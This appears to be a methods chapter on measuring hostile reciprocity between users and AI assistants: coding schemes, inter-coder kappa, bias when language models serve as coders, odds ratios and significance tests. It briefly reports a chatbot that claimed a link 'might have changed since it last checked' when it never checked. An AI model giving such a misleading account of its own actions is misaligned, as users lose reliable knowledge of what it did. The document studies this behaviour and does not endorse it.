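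Explanations can be hard to tell from defensiveness. When coding couples' conversations, a calm excuse counts as neutral and an indignant one as hostile, but text rarely shows indignation. Coders can instead look at who gets the blame. Erdal quotes a chatbot that repeatedly gave a user the wrong web address for laptop software. It apologised and suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked. The explanation was misleading but didn't blame the user, so the turn counts as an apology without a fix.

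### One code or several, and how strong

A long assistant turn may contain an apology, a correction and a lecture, so coders need a rule for choosing one code. People who code couples' conversations face the same problem in five seconds of speech, and Heyman and colleagues have them choose the most salient behaviour. High-intensity statements take priority over low-intensity ones, so coders give a strongly positive code when a partner finishes a mild criticism and then says "you know I love you". In the scheme proposed here, any negative code takes priority over any positive one, which makes hostility harder to miss but can hide a real attempt at repair.

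The priority rule affects the results. *Marital Interaction Coding System* (Heyman, Weiss and Eddy, 1995) compared the third and fourth versions of MICS on archived data from 994 couples. The fourth version's rules for choosing among simultaneous codes produced more blame and less invalidation in the coded data. They also lowered autodependence, a form of persistence and one of the main quantities that a reciprocity study has to measure.

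A good compromise is for coders to tick every code that appears in a turn and for a program to pick the highest-ranked one. Each turn then has one code for counting transitions, and researchers can try another ranking later without recoding. However, longer turns have more room for negative remarks. If assistants write longer replies to hostile users, some of the apparent reciprocity will be due to length alone, so researchers should also record the length of each turn.

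Categories don't capture intensity. Ramos and colleagues had coders rate behaviours from 1 to 7 and emotions from 0 to 7. Such ratings can help researchers study sequences only if coders rate every turn rather than the conversation as a whole. Liekmeier and colleagues instead ranked the categories, numbering the negative codes from 6 for criticism to 12 for belligerence. This assumes that any belligerence is worse than any criticism, and averaging the numbers assumes that the steps between them are equal. Coders can avoid both assumptions by separately rating each complaint or negative turn as mild, moderate or severe.

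The categories are enough to measure reciprocity, but escalation can depend on intensity. An assistant that answers every insult with a mildly defensive remark reciprocates each time, yet it may be de-escalating the conflict.

### A coded conversation

In this invented conversation, a user wants to bake a birthday cake in a smaller tin.

| Turn | Party | What happens | Detailed code | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
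| 1 | U | Pastes a recipe and asks for smaller quantities | Neutral | 0 |
| 2 | A | Reduces everything except the flour | Neutral | 0 |
| 3 | U | Says that's wrong, because the flour is the same | Complaint | 0 |
| 4 | A | Apologises and repeats the same amount of flour | Apology without a fix | 0 |
| 5 | U | Asks whether the assistant even knows what flour is | Contempt | − |
| 6 | A | Replies that it only used what the user typed | Defensiveness | − |
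| 7 | U | Says the flour is in the first line and it should read it again | Complaint | 0 |
| 8 | A | Apologises, corrects the flour, and adds that careful cooks check a recipe before starting | Lecturing | − |
| 9 | U | Says "Fine" and asks about the baking time | Neutral | 0 |
| 10 | A | Gives a time | Neutral | 0 |
| 11 | U | Thanks the assistant and apologises for snapping | Repair or thanks | + |
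| 12 | A | Says that birthdays are stressful and wishes the user a happy one | Warmth | + |

At turn 9, "Fine" could express relief or sulking. A coder with a recording could probably tell which, but one with only the text has to code it as neutral. At turn 8, the assistant finally fixes the problem, but the summary code omits the fix because the lecture ranks above the apology. The fix remains in the data only if the coder ticked both the lecture and the apology.

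### What merging hides

Five user codes and nine assistant codes allow 45 transitions in each direction, and most would be too rare to analyse. Merging the codes into three for each speaker reduces this to nine. It is hard to decide which codes to merge, and Heyman complains that couples researchers have done so in idiosyncratic ways, with little attention to whether the resulting categories were sound.

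There is some support for merging many codes into a few. *Understanding the Associations Between Attachment Insecurity, Emotional Flooding, and Conflict Behaviors* cites a synthesis of several studies in which couples' behaviours fell into two groups, negative and non-negative. But the paper also argues for coding intensity, since otherwise contempt and irritation look the same.

Researchers also shouldn't assume that one way of merging codes suits both users and assistants, because the same emotion may belong to different patterns in each. Johnson (2002) describes an analysis in which wives' anger went together with both partners' contempt and belligerence, while husbands' anger went together with husbands' stonewalling.

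The cake conversation shows how much the choice of merge matters. The table uses the narrow merge. The broad merge, which a researcher might use to get more cases, also counts complaints and apologies without a fix as negative.

| | Narrow merge | Broad merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant negative after a negative user turn | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Assistant negative after any other user turn | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
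| User negative after a negative assistant turn | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| User negative after any other assistant turn | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 |

Under the narrow merge, the user never answers negativity with negativity. Under the broad merge, the assistant always reciprocates and the user reciprocates slightly, so the conversation looks like a weak cycle. The numbers are far too small to prove anything, but the broad merge could have the same effect in a large dataset. Much of the apparent extra reciprocity comes from a user pointing out a mistake and an assistant failing to correct it.

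The contempt at turn 5 came straight after an apology that changed nothing, which seems to have annoyed the user. Both merges hide this. The narrow merge groups the apology with ordinary answers, so the contempt seems unprovoked, while the broad merge groups it with insults, so the contempt looks like retaliation. Researchers with enough data should keep apologies without a fix as a separate category and count how often contempt follows them.

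## Coding the turns and checking that coders agree

Two coders using the same scheme will still code some turns differently. If their errors are random, real reciprocity becomes harder to detect. But if they are more likely to code a turn as negative when the previous turn was hostile, they can produce reciprocity that isn't there. Researchers therefore need to know which turns coders get wrong as well as how often they make mistakes.

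### Training and double coding

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice*, used a fairly standard procedure to code 70 sessions in which Chinese teenagers practised speaking English with a chatbot. Two English teachers coded the first 200 turns together in a two-hour training session. They then coded the rest of the 4,922 turns independently, and the first author reviewed every disagreement and made the final decision. Jointly coded turns shouldn't count towards the measure of agreement, because the coders have discussed them.

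Most projects can't afford to have two people code every conversation. A cheaper plan is to have one person code them all and a second person recode a random sample. Neither coder knows which conversations are in the sample, because coders may take more care over conversations they know someone is checking.

Coders also shouldn't know the hypothesis or which model wrote the replies. Similarly, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) point out in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* that the clinicians who assess patients in clinical trials often don't know who received which treatment. Coders should receive conversations from different models in shuffled order, so that a coder who gradually becomes stricter doesn't make the last model look worst.

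### Kappa

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of turns to which both coders gave the same code. For a rare code, this share is high even when the coders hardly agree about it. Suppose two coders each code the same 1,000 turns:

| | B: negative | B: not negative | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: negative | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| A: not negative | 25 | 940 | 965 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

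The two coders agree on 950 of the 1,000 turns, or 95%. But 940 of those are turns that neither coder called negative. Of the 60 turns that at least one coder called negative, they agree on only 10.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. If each coder had scattered 35 negative codes at random, both would have marked about 1.2 turns negative (3.5% of 3.5% of 1,000) and about 931.2 turns not negative. Chance alone would therefore give 93.2% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

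κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.950 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. He and colleagues identified codes with a kappa below 0.60 as weak, and by that standard these coders need more training or a clearer definition of "negative".

Kappa also depends on how common the code is. Suppose each coder independently catches 90% of truly negative turns and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 30% of turns are negative, their kappa will be about 0.80. If only 2% are negative, it will be about 0.42, although the coders are just as accurate. A low kappa on a rare code can therefore come from careful coders, but it still means that many of the turns they flag are doubtful. Researchers should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements so that readers can tell how rare the code was.

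Researchers should report kappa separately for each code. In He and colleagues' study, kappa ranged from 0.25 to 0.88. It was lowest for disagreement, which the teachers who did the coding found hard to tell from an ordinary negative answer. Disagreement is probably the code in that scheme closest to the conflict codes that a reciprocity study needs. An average over all the codes would have hidden this problem, because the coders agreed more on the easier codes.

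Because hostility is rare, it makes sense to double-code extra conversations that are likely to contain it. Researchers should report kappa for these conversations separately, since a higher share of negative turns tends to raise kappa.

Agreement can also change as coding goes on. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who worked on board-game puzzles with help from an AI assistant. One of the researchers coded 150 user turns by hand to check the automatic codes. After a pause partway through, the researcher's threshold for "thinking aloud" shifted. Kappa with the automatic codes was 0.40 for the first 65 turns and 0.67 for the other 85. The researcher then recoded the first 65 in a new order, without seeing the earlier codes. The two passes agreed at only 0.40 on thinking aloud, compared with 0.84 to 0.96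 on every other code.

To catch such drift, researchers can mix some already coded conversations back into the pile every week or so and compare the new codes with the old ones. If the codes differ, the coders should discuss the definition and recode everything they have coded since the last check where the codes matched.

### Agreement on totals and agreement on sequences

The two coders in the table each found 35 negative turns, so they would report the same base rate. They could still disagree completely about reciprocity. Suppose a user insults the assistant at turn 5. Coder A marks the assistant's reply at turn 6 as negative, while coder B marks turn 8 instead. Their totals match, but only A has recorded the assistant responding to the insult with a negative turn.

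Coders who agree well on single turns may agree less on transitions, because a transition is correct only if both of its codes are. If coder B confirms 80% of coder A's negative turns, and the disagreements fall at random, B will confirm only about 64% of A's pairs of negative turns. Researchers can check agreement on transitions by treating "negative user turn, then negative assistant turn" as a code and calculating its kappa. They can also calculate reciprocity separately from each coder's codes and compare the results.

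Either check requires both coders to code whole conversations. Li and colleagues spread their 150 turns across as many participants as possible, which is sensible for testing individual codes but gives almost no information about pairs.

### Language models as coders

A large log has too many turns for people to code, so researchers increasingly use language models. Li and colleagues used three models, one each from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and took the majority vote on each code. On 60 user turns, agreement between the majority vote and one of the researchers was 0.77, measured by kappa.

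On the later sample of 150 turns, where the researcher saw only the text of each turn, agreement varied a lot by code:

| Code | Kappa with the researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Asking for the solution | 0.94 |
| Acknowledging the assistant | 0.75 |
| Asking about a specific move | 0.73 |
| Asking about rules or the board | 0.65 |
| Thinking aloud | 0.62 |
| Commenting on the interaction or oneself | 0.47 |

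The code with the weakest agreement matters most here because it covers remarks such as "I lost comprehensively, following your advice", which the scheme in the previous section would call a complaint. The researcher found 21 of these comments and the panel only 10. With so few cases, the 95% interval for kappa is wide, from 0.21 to 0.68. The three models also agreed poorly with each other about whether the assistant was giving positive, negative or neutral feedback, with kappas between 0.28 and 0.56. Models seem to recognise requests well but attitudes much less reliably. The English teachers had a similar difficulty, but the two studies used different codes, so we can't tell from them whether people or models are better at coding attitudes.

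Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because copies of one model make many of the same mistakes and can agree closely on wrong codes. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini code material from education, law, sociology and medicine. When the copies disagreed, they debated for up to three rounds and wrote a new rule, then both recoded everything. Kappa between the copies was above 0.85 for every code, but their F1 score against the datasets' own labels (an accuracy measure that penalises misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.31 to 0.89.

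GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and current ones would probably score higher, but the gap between agreement and accuracy could remain whenever the coders share their training. Kim and Mitchell also found that accuracy was higher after longer debates in which the copies settled fewer of their disagreements. Cases where the models still disagree after a debate are therefore good ones to send to a human.

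### How a coder can create reciprocity

Coders who read a conversation in order can be influenced by earlier turns when they interpret each new one. For example, a short reply such as "Check the second column" may sound curt after an insult but helpful after a polite question.

Suppose that 10% of an assistant's turns are truly negative, whatever the user has just said, so there is no reciprocity. The coder catches every negative turn, but also wrongly marks as negative 2% of the other turns that follow a calm user turn and 10% of those that follow a hostile one.

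| | After a calm turn | After a hostile turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly negative | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly coded as negative | 18 | 90 |
| Total coded as negative | 118 | 190 |
| Coded rate | 11.8% | 19.0% |

The assistant now appears to respond to hostility with hostility. The odds ratio is about 1.75, whereas it would be 1 if the user's turn made no difference. In a large log, this result would be highly statistically significant, because more data doesn't remove a consistent error.

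This error does not show up in kappa either. If one in ten assistant turns follows a hostile user turn, this coder is right about 97.5% of all turns and has a kappa of 0.87 against the true codes. A second coder who reads the same turns as curt will agree with the first, which makes the false result look more reliable.

An error rate that is the same in both columns does less harm. If the coder had wrongly marked 10% of non-negative turns as negative in both columns, both coded rates would be 19% and the odds ratio would be 1. But uniform errors make real reciprocity look weaker. If the true rates were 10% and 30%, for instance, the same 10% error would lower the odds ratio from about 3.9 to 2.5.

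*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found this problem in language models that label online comments. It compared seven models with the majority votes of human raters on 1.25 million news comments and five other collections. The models tended to treat addressing someone as "you" as a sign of toxicity. People use "you" more in some parts of a conversation than in others, so the models' errors changed the measured patterns, such as whether toxic comments draw toxic replies. A model that agreed better with human raters overall could still get the pattern wrong. Chats with an assistant may be especially prone to this error because assistants often answer complaints with "You're right", and a model could label that apology as hostile.

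### Methods that invite the error

Some researchers tell the model to make neighbouring codes match. Na and Feng (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data*, used language models to code discussions among groups of students. They wrote in their prompt that the code for a piece of text and those for its surrounding sentences "should be consistent". Afterwards, GPT-4o compared each code with the next one and changed those that didn't fit, repeating this until nothing changed. This altered 17% of the codes, and kappa with human coders rose from 0.64 to 0.83.

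The method makes sense for what Na and Feng were coding, which was the students' activity, such as planning or working out an answer. A question about the plan and the reply to it usually belong to the same activity. But a reciprocity study is trying to find out whether one hostile turn follows another. A model told that neighbouring codes should match will tend to code the reply to a hostile turn as hostile too, and the consistency check would then remove many of the counterexamples.

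Na and Feng also had GPT-4o rewrite each utterance before coding to make it clearer in context. One student's single word, "validate", became a full sentence about what validation involves. If a model did this to a terse reply in an argument, it might add anger from the previous turn to the text, and hiding that turn from the coder wouldn't remove it.

A coder can also be influenced by its own earlier codes. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) used a language model to label manipulative replies in 202 chatbot conversations. The model received a summary of the whole conversation and, after the first batch, its labels for the previous five exchanges. Successive labels were correlated, with a median of 0.35 for manipulation. Schessl acknowledges that the analysis can't separate two possible causes, persistent manipulation and the context given to the model. The summary also covered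 later turns, which a coder shouldn't see.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, directly tested whether earlier verdicts influence later ones. Twelve models judged code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh session or after 5 to 50 other items that had mostly received the same answer. Temkit reports that the earlier answers shifted the next one towards them by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large for items the models were unsure about, and five earlier items had as much effect as fifty. It was weaker for forum comments than for code, and the evidence for it in comments was borderline. Still, a model that codes a whole argument in one session could extend a run of two or three correct negative codes by wrongly coding the next turns as negative. Temkit's remedy is to start a fresh session for every item.

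### How much does context change the codes?

Studies of human raters disagree on whether context makes comments seem more or less toxic. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) had two groups rate 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, one with the previous comment and the discussion title and one without. Context made some comments seem more toxic and others less. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) used a larger set of 10,000 posts and found that most ratings stayed the same, and most of those that changed shifted toward less toxic.

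*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also found that showing raters the context mainly changed labels from toxic to non-toxic. It attributes this to the surrounding conversation, which was mostly positive or neutral. If raters are more lenient after calm turns but not after hostile ones, the labels will show reciprocity that isn't in the conversations. But many of the changes were probably corrections, since raters need context to tell, for example, that friends trading mock insults aren't being hostile.

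With language models, the direction of the effect depends on the model. Guerra and colleagues had six models rate the same answers to factual questions with and without other people's answers in view. When those other answers were all correct, one model's ratings rose, four models' ratings fell, and one model's hardly changed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that irrelevant context made almost no difference to the accuracy of most models that judge safety. But the previous turn in an argument is highly relevant, and overall accuracy can stay the same while errors move from one kind of turn to another. Researchers will have to measure the effect for their own coders and codes.

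### What a blind coder misses

The simplest way to keep surrounding turns from influencing a code is to show the coder each turn alone, in random order. Li and colleagues had a panel of models code each turn from only its text and the list of codes. They found that a user's request for the solution multiplied the odds that the assistant would name the best move by about 13. The models didn't see the request when they coded the reply, so it can't have influenced their coding.

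Coding each turn without seeing the surrounding turns works for codes that are visible in the words, such as naming a move, but works badly for sarcasm. "Great job" is praise after a correct answer and contempt after the third wrong one. Without that context, a coder also can't tell whether an apology came with a fix, or whether a user is quoting the assistant's words back to mock it.

These misses can hide real reciprocity. Suppose an assistant is truly negative in 10% of turns after calm user turns and 20% after hostile ones, an odds ratio of 2.25. Suppose also that sarcasm makes up a tenth of the negative turns that follow calm user turns and a quarter of those that follow hostile ones. A blind coder who misses all the sarcasm will record rates of 9% and 15%, an odds ratio of about 1.78. In the earlier example, a coder who saw the context recorded an odds ratio of 1.75 when there was no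 reciprocity. An odds ratio near 1.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the coder saw and which kinds of mistakes they make.

### Measuring and correcting the error

The best approach is to code each turn twice. The coder first judges the turn alone, then sees the earlier turns and either keeps the code or changes it, giving a short reason for any change. Guerra and colleagues suggest a similar order for AI judges. If the coder is a language model, the second judgement should come from a fresh session so that the first doesn't influence it. Researchers should then count the changes after calm turns and after hostile turns separately, and calculate reciprocity once from the first codes and once from the second. If reciprocity appears only in the second codes, someone should read the changed turns. A reason such as "sarcastic, since the answer was wrong" supports the result,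 but one such as "sounds tense" doesn't.

A swap test measures the error more directly. The researcher takes assistant turns that are clearly not negative, such as plain answers to factual questions, and shows each one to the coder twice, once after a calm request and once after a hostile request for the same thing. The assistant's words are the same both times, so any difference in the codes comes from the coder. With 200 such turns, the error rates in the worked example would produce about 4 false alarms after calm requests and 20 after hostile ones. The researcher has to choose the turns carefully, because a hostile request can change the meaning of some replies, as when "Happy to help!" follows an insult and may be sarcastic.

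Once researchers know the error rates, they can correct the results. They need a sample in which people have carefully coded both the turn and the one before it. From this they estimate the hit rate (the share of truly negative turns that the automatic coder marks negative) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other turns that it marks negative). Then:

true rate = (coded rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

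In the worked example, the hit rate is 1. The formula gives (0.118 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 10% after calm turns and (0.19 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 10% after hostile turns, so the false reciprocity disappears.

Researchers need to estimate the error rates separately for turns that follow a hostile turn and turns that follow a non-hostile one. If one turn in ten follows a hostile one, the false-alarm rate over all turns is 2.8%. Using that rate for both groups would raise the odds ratio from 1.75 to 1.96, making the error worse. Because hostile turns are rare, the human-coded sample should oversample the turns that follow them. The final margin of error should also include the uncertainty in the estimated error rates.

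The human codes have to be independent of the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which used both people and language models to label text, showed people the model's labels only after they had made their own judgement, because seeing a label first can anchor them to it. Human coders should also follow the same two steps, because context can bias them too.

A model shouldn't be the only coder of turns written by its own family. Temkit cites research showing that language models favour text they generated themselves. If Claude were the only coder in a comparison of Claude with ChatGPT, this bias could make Claude seem less hostile. A panel like Li and colleagues', with one model per developer, limits each family to one vote in three. It doesn't solve the problem of context, though. When Guerra and colleagues removed every rating that a model had given to its own family, context still shifted each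 model's ratings in the same direction as before. A majority vote will also keep any error that two of the three models share, so researchers should calculate reciprocity from each model's codes separately and publish those results beside the panel's.

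## Computing reciprocity corrected for base rates

Once every turn is coded, a researcher can test for reciprocity by comparing how often the assistant is negative after negative user turns with how often it is after other turns.

### Two sets of a thousand transitions

Here are two invented sets of transitions from user to assistant, with 1,000 in each.

| | Assistant negative | Assistant not negative | Total | Share negative |
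| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set A, user negative | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Set A, user not negative | 45 | 855 | 900 | 5% |
| Set B, user negative | 160 | 240 | 400 | 40% |
| Set B, user not negative | 240 | 360 | 600 | 40% |

The last column gives the *conditional probability* of a negative assistant turn, which is its chance given what the user just did. The assistant in set A shows reciprocity because it is four times as likely to be negative after a negative user turn as after any other. The assistant in set B shows none because it is negative 40% of the time whatever the user does. Comparing only the chances after a negative user turn, 0.20 in set A and 0.40 in set B, could wrongly suggest that B's assistant reciprocates more.

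*Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 29.67% of replies to negative posts were negative, 53.36% neutral and 16.97% positive. One of its tests showed that the negative share was below one half, so most replies to negative posts aren't negative. But we can't tell from this whether negativity spreads, because that depends on how often agents reply negatively to other posts. If they did so 10% of the time, the odds of a negative reply would be about 3.8 times as high after a negative post as after other posts. If they did so 30% of the time, the odds would be almost the same.

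Researchers also have to choose what to compare the conditional probability with. The University of Oregon notes use the overall base rate, testing whether a husband is negative more often after his wife's negative turns than he is in general. But the overall rate includes the turns that follow negative ones, which narrows the gap. In set A the base rate is 6.5%, so the gap is 13.5 percentage points, a little less than the 15 points between the two rows. Suppose instead that users were negative in 900 of the 1,000 turns and the assistant behaved as before. The base rate would rise to 18.5% and the gap would shrink to 1.5 points. Comparing the two rows with each other avoids this problem.

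### Measures of association

The letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* stand for the four counts in a set, read across the top row and then the bottom row, and *N* is their total. In set A, the counts are 20, 80, 45 and 855, so *N* is 1,000.

| Measure | Formula | Set A | Set B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in conditional probabilities | a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | ad / bc | 4.75 | 1 |
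| Log odds ratio | ln(ad / bc) | 1.56 | 0 |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.65 | 0 |
| Phi | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.18 | 0 |
| z | phi × √N | 5.8 | 0 |

All six agree that set B has no reciprocity. They can disagree about which of two sets has more.

The difference in conditional probabilities is the easiest measure to explain: a negative user turn goes with a 15-point rise in the chance of a negative reply. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) used this difference as a "reciprocity index" for friendlier behaviour, self-disclosure by users and empathy by a chatbot. When the chatbot had a persona that matched the user's own group, it was much more likely to show empathy right after the user disclosed something personal, with an index of 0.364. The index was smaller for a chatbot with no persona, partly because it showed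 empathy almost all the time and had little room to show more.

Because assistants are rarely hostile, the difference between their rates of negativity after hostile and other turns can understate reciprocity. If an assistant is negative after 1% of hostile turns and 0.01% of others, the difference is about one percentage point. That looks negligible, but the assistant is a hundred times more likely to be negative after a hostile turn.

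The odds ratio reflects that hundredfold change. Odds are the number of negative turns divided by the number of non-negative ones. In set A, they are 20 to 80 (0.25) after a negative user turn and 45 to 855 (about 0.053) after any other, so the odds ratio is 4.75. The probability of a negative reply rises only fourfold, from 5% to 20%. The odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are almost equal when negativity is rare, but they differ more as it becomes common. For example, going from 50% to 80% quadruples the odds but makes a negative turn only 1.6 times as likely.

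Researchers usually take the logarithms of odds ratios before averaging them or calculating a margin of error. Halving the odds gives a ratio of 0.5 and doubling them gives a ratio of 2. These ratios average to 1.25, even though the two changes cancel out. The logarithms of the ratios are −0.69 and +0.69, which average to zero.

Yule's Q rescales the odds ratio to a range from −1 to +1 by dividing the odds ratio minus one by the odds ratio plus one. It carries the same information as the odds ratio but is easier to read. *Quantifying Contingent Relations From Direct Observation Data* compares Q with two kinds of difference in probabilities and reports that Q has become a recommended statistic for sequences of behaviour. But very different behaviour can produce the same Q. *Comparing Two Methods of Quantifying Response-Stimulus Relations* identified two different pairs of conditional probabilities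 with identical Q. Set A's Q of 0.65 would also come from an assistant that was negative after 83% of hostile turns and 50% of others. A user would find that assistant far worse to deal with, and an insult would raise the chance of a rude reply by 33 percentage points rather than 15. Researchers should report the two conditional probabilities beside whichever index they choose.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. Set A's 0.18 is stronger than it looks, because phi can't reach 1 with 100 negative user turns and only 65 negative assistant turns. If every negative assistant turn had followed a negative user turn, phi would be 0.79.

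Phi has a worse drawback for comparing chatbots: it depends on how often users are hostile. Suppose an assistant responds negatively to 20% of hostile turns and 5% of other turns, however common hostile turns are. If 1% of user turns are hostile, phi is 0.07, and if half are, it is 0.23. The odds ratio is 4.75 in both cases. Zeng and colleagues found that the rate of user hostility varies widely between models, so a ranking by phi would partly reflect how hostile each model's users are.

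### The z score and its corrected formula

Couples researchers long relied on the z score. It shows how many standard errors separate the observed result from what chance would produce, and values beyond about ±2 arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The usual way to write it compares the conditional probability with the overall base rate:

z = (conditional rate − base rate) / √[base rate × (1 − base rate) × (1 − share of earlier turns that are negative) / number of negative earlier turns]

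For set A:

z = (0.20 − 0.065) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × 0.90 / 100) ≈ 5.8

This gives exactly the same result as multiplying phi by the square root of *N*. Some software calls it the "adjusted residual".

The 0.90 was missing from the formula that researchers used before 1982. Sackett had proposed that version and Gottman had published a proof of it, but Allison and Liker showed that it was wrong. It treats the base rate as known in advance, even though researchers calculate it from the observed transitions, including those that follow negative turns. Because the base rate and the rate after negative turns share data, they tend to rise and fall together by chance, so the gap between them varies less than the old formula implies.

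In set A the mistake hardly matters, since the old formula gives 5.5. It matters more when negativity is common. If half of one partner's turns are negative, the old formula gives a z of 1.8 when the correct value is 2.5, and the researcher wrongly reports no significant reciprocity. Distressed couples are negative more often than happy ones, so the old formula understates their reciprocity more. The mistake therefore can't explain why studies that used the old formula found more reciprocity in distressed couples. Allison and Liker also warned that ignoring persistence can mislead, and correcting the formula doesn't fix that.

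Neither version should serve as a measure of how strong reciprocity is. Suppose a researcher collects twice as much data from set A's assistant, and its behaviour doesn't change:

| | Set A | Set A with every count doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in conditional probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Odds ratio | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Yule's Q | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Phi | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| z | 5.8 | 8.2 |

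Doubling the data multiplies z by the square root of two because the evidence is stronger, even though the assistant is no more reciprocal. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, almost half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, so Vicuna would tend to get by far the largest z even if all 25 models reciprocated equally.

In a large log, z says little even about a single model. Zeng and colleagues had 721,020 transitions from assistant to user. If half of those followed one kind of assistant turn and half another, hostility rates of 1.70% and 1.77% would differ significantly, though no one would care about such a difference. What they found was more substantial: users were hostile after 3.16% of turns in which the assistant apologised and after 1.66% of other turns, an odds ratio of 1.94. That ratio, along with the two percentages, is the result worth reporting. (It doesn't show that apologies cause hostility,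 since assistants tend to apologise when something has already gone wrong.)

### Margins of error

An odds ratio needs an interval around it to show how precise it is. The statistics pages of MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, give the variance of the log odds ratio as the sum of one over each of the four counts. For set A:

1/20 + 1/80 + 1/45 + 1/855 ≈ 0.086

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.29. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 1.56 gives a range from 0.98 to 2.13 on the log scale, or an odds ratio between 2.7 and 8.4. More than half of the variance comes from the first term, which reflects the 20 hostile turns that drew a negative reply. Another hundred hostile user turns would narrow the interval a lot, while a thousand more polite exchanges would barely change it.

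Dividing the log odds ratio by its standard error gives another z, which is 5.3 for set A. Researchers can also test Yule's Q directly. *Direct Observation of the Behaviour of Females with Rett Syndrome*, which examined how people with this developmental disorder behaved before and after adults paid attention to them, used this formula:

z = Q / √[0.25 × (1 − Q²)² × (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For set A the result is 7.7, so the same table has a z of 5.3, 5.8 or 7.7 depending on the formula, since each uses a different approximation. This association is strong enough that all three lead to the same conclusion. The choice could change the conclusion when z is near the significance threshold, so researchers should pick a test before they see the results and name it when they report them.

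The Rett syndrome study tested ten lags in each direction. With so many tests, some results will pass the usual threshold by luck, so the study required a z above 3.09, which would occur by chance about one time in a thousand. A chatbot study that tested nine lags in both directions would run 18 tests and produce about one false alarm on average at the usual threshold. Lag 1 is the obvious place to look for whether each party answers the other in kind, and the other lags can be exploratory.

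All of these formulas also assume that transitions are independent. Transitions from the same conversation usually aren't, so intervals computed from pooled counts tend to be too narrow.

### Comparing two groups by shuffling

To compare two models, researchers can calculate an index for each conversation and compare the models' averages. In 1996 Roger Bakeman, Duncan McArthur and Vicenç Quera used sampled permutations to compare three indices for detecting differences between groups: the log odds ratio, phi and a version of kappa adapted to sequences.

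Suppose a researcher has 20 long conversations with each of two models. The log odds ratio averages 1.2 for one model and 0.7 for the other, a gap of 0.5. If the models behave alike, it shouldn't matter which name is attached to which conversation. So a program shuffles the names among the 40 conversations and recalculates the gap, repeating this perhaps 10,000 times because there are too many possible splits (about 138 billion) to try them all. If 300 of those shuffles produce a gap of 0.5 or more in either direction, the probability of getting such a gap by chance is about 3%.

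The method doesn't assume that the index follows a bell curve, which is useful because the index can take only a few values in short conversations. The program must shuffle whole conversations rather than single turns, because turns from the same argument aren't independent. It should also keep each user's conversations together where researchers can identify users.

Shuffling can also test for reciprocity within a conversation. The program shuffles the assistant's codes, leaves the user's codes in place, and checks how often a random order matches the user's negativity as closely as the real order did. The R package *LagSequential*, available on CRAN, includes randomization tests as well as z, adjusted residuals and Yule's Q. Bakeman's page at Georgia State University offers GSEQ, a program built for this kind of analysis.

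Loading the data incorrectly can create false transitions in any such program. *LagSequential* reads either a single stream of codes or a table of transition counts. If a researcher joins a thousand conversations into one stream, the program will count a transition from the last assistant turn of each conversation to the first user turn of the next, which is usually by someone else. In a log where conversations average two exchanges, about half of the transitions from assistant to user would be false. Researchers can avoid this by counting the transitions within each conversation and supplying the table. The codes must also identify the party, with separate codes for "user negative" and "assistant negative".

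### How group size affected a study of violent couples

Cordova and colleagues' 1993 study of couples with a violent husband shows how a pooled z can mislead. They coded the couples' arguments with MICS, calculated z scores for negative reciprocity at lags 1 to 9, and pooled the scores within each group. At lag 1, the pooled z was 13.41 for the 29 violent couples, 5.34 for the 15 distressed nonviolent couples, and 3.93 for the 13 happy couples.

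The violent couples' pooled z is two and a half times that of the distressed couples, but some of that difference may come from group size. The usual way to pool z scores is to add them up and divide by the square root of how many there are. Under that formula, a larger group gets a larger pooled z even if every couple has the same positive z. If every couple in the study had a z of 1.5, the pooled scores would be 8.1, 5.8 and 5.4, and the violent couples would seem the most reciprocal only because there were more of them.

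Dividing a pooled z by the square root of the number of couples gives the average per couple:

| Group | Couples | Pooled z at lag 1 | Average z per couple, if pooled in the usual way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent husband | 29 | 13.41 | 2.5 |
| Distressed, nonviolent | 15 | 5.34 | 1.4 |
| Happy | 13 | 3.93 | 1.1 |

The order is the same, but the gaps are much smaller. Fifteen couples like those in the violent group would have a pooled z of about 9.6, so nearly half the difference between 13.41 and 5.34 comes from the number of couples.

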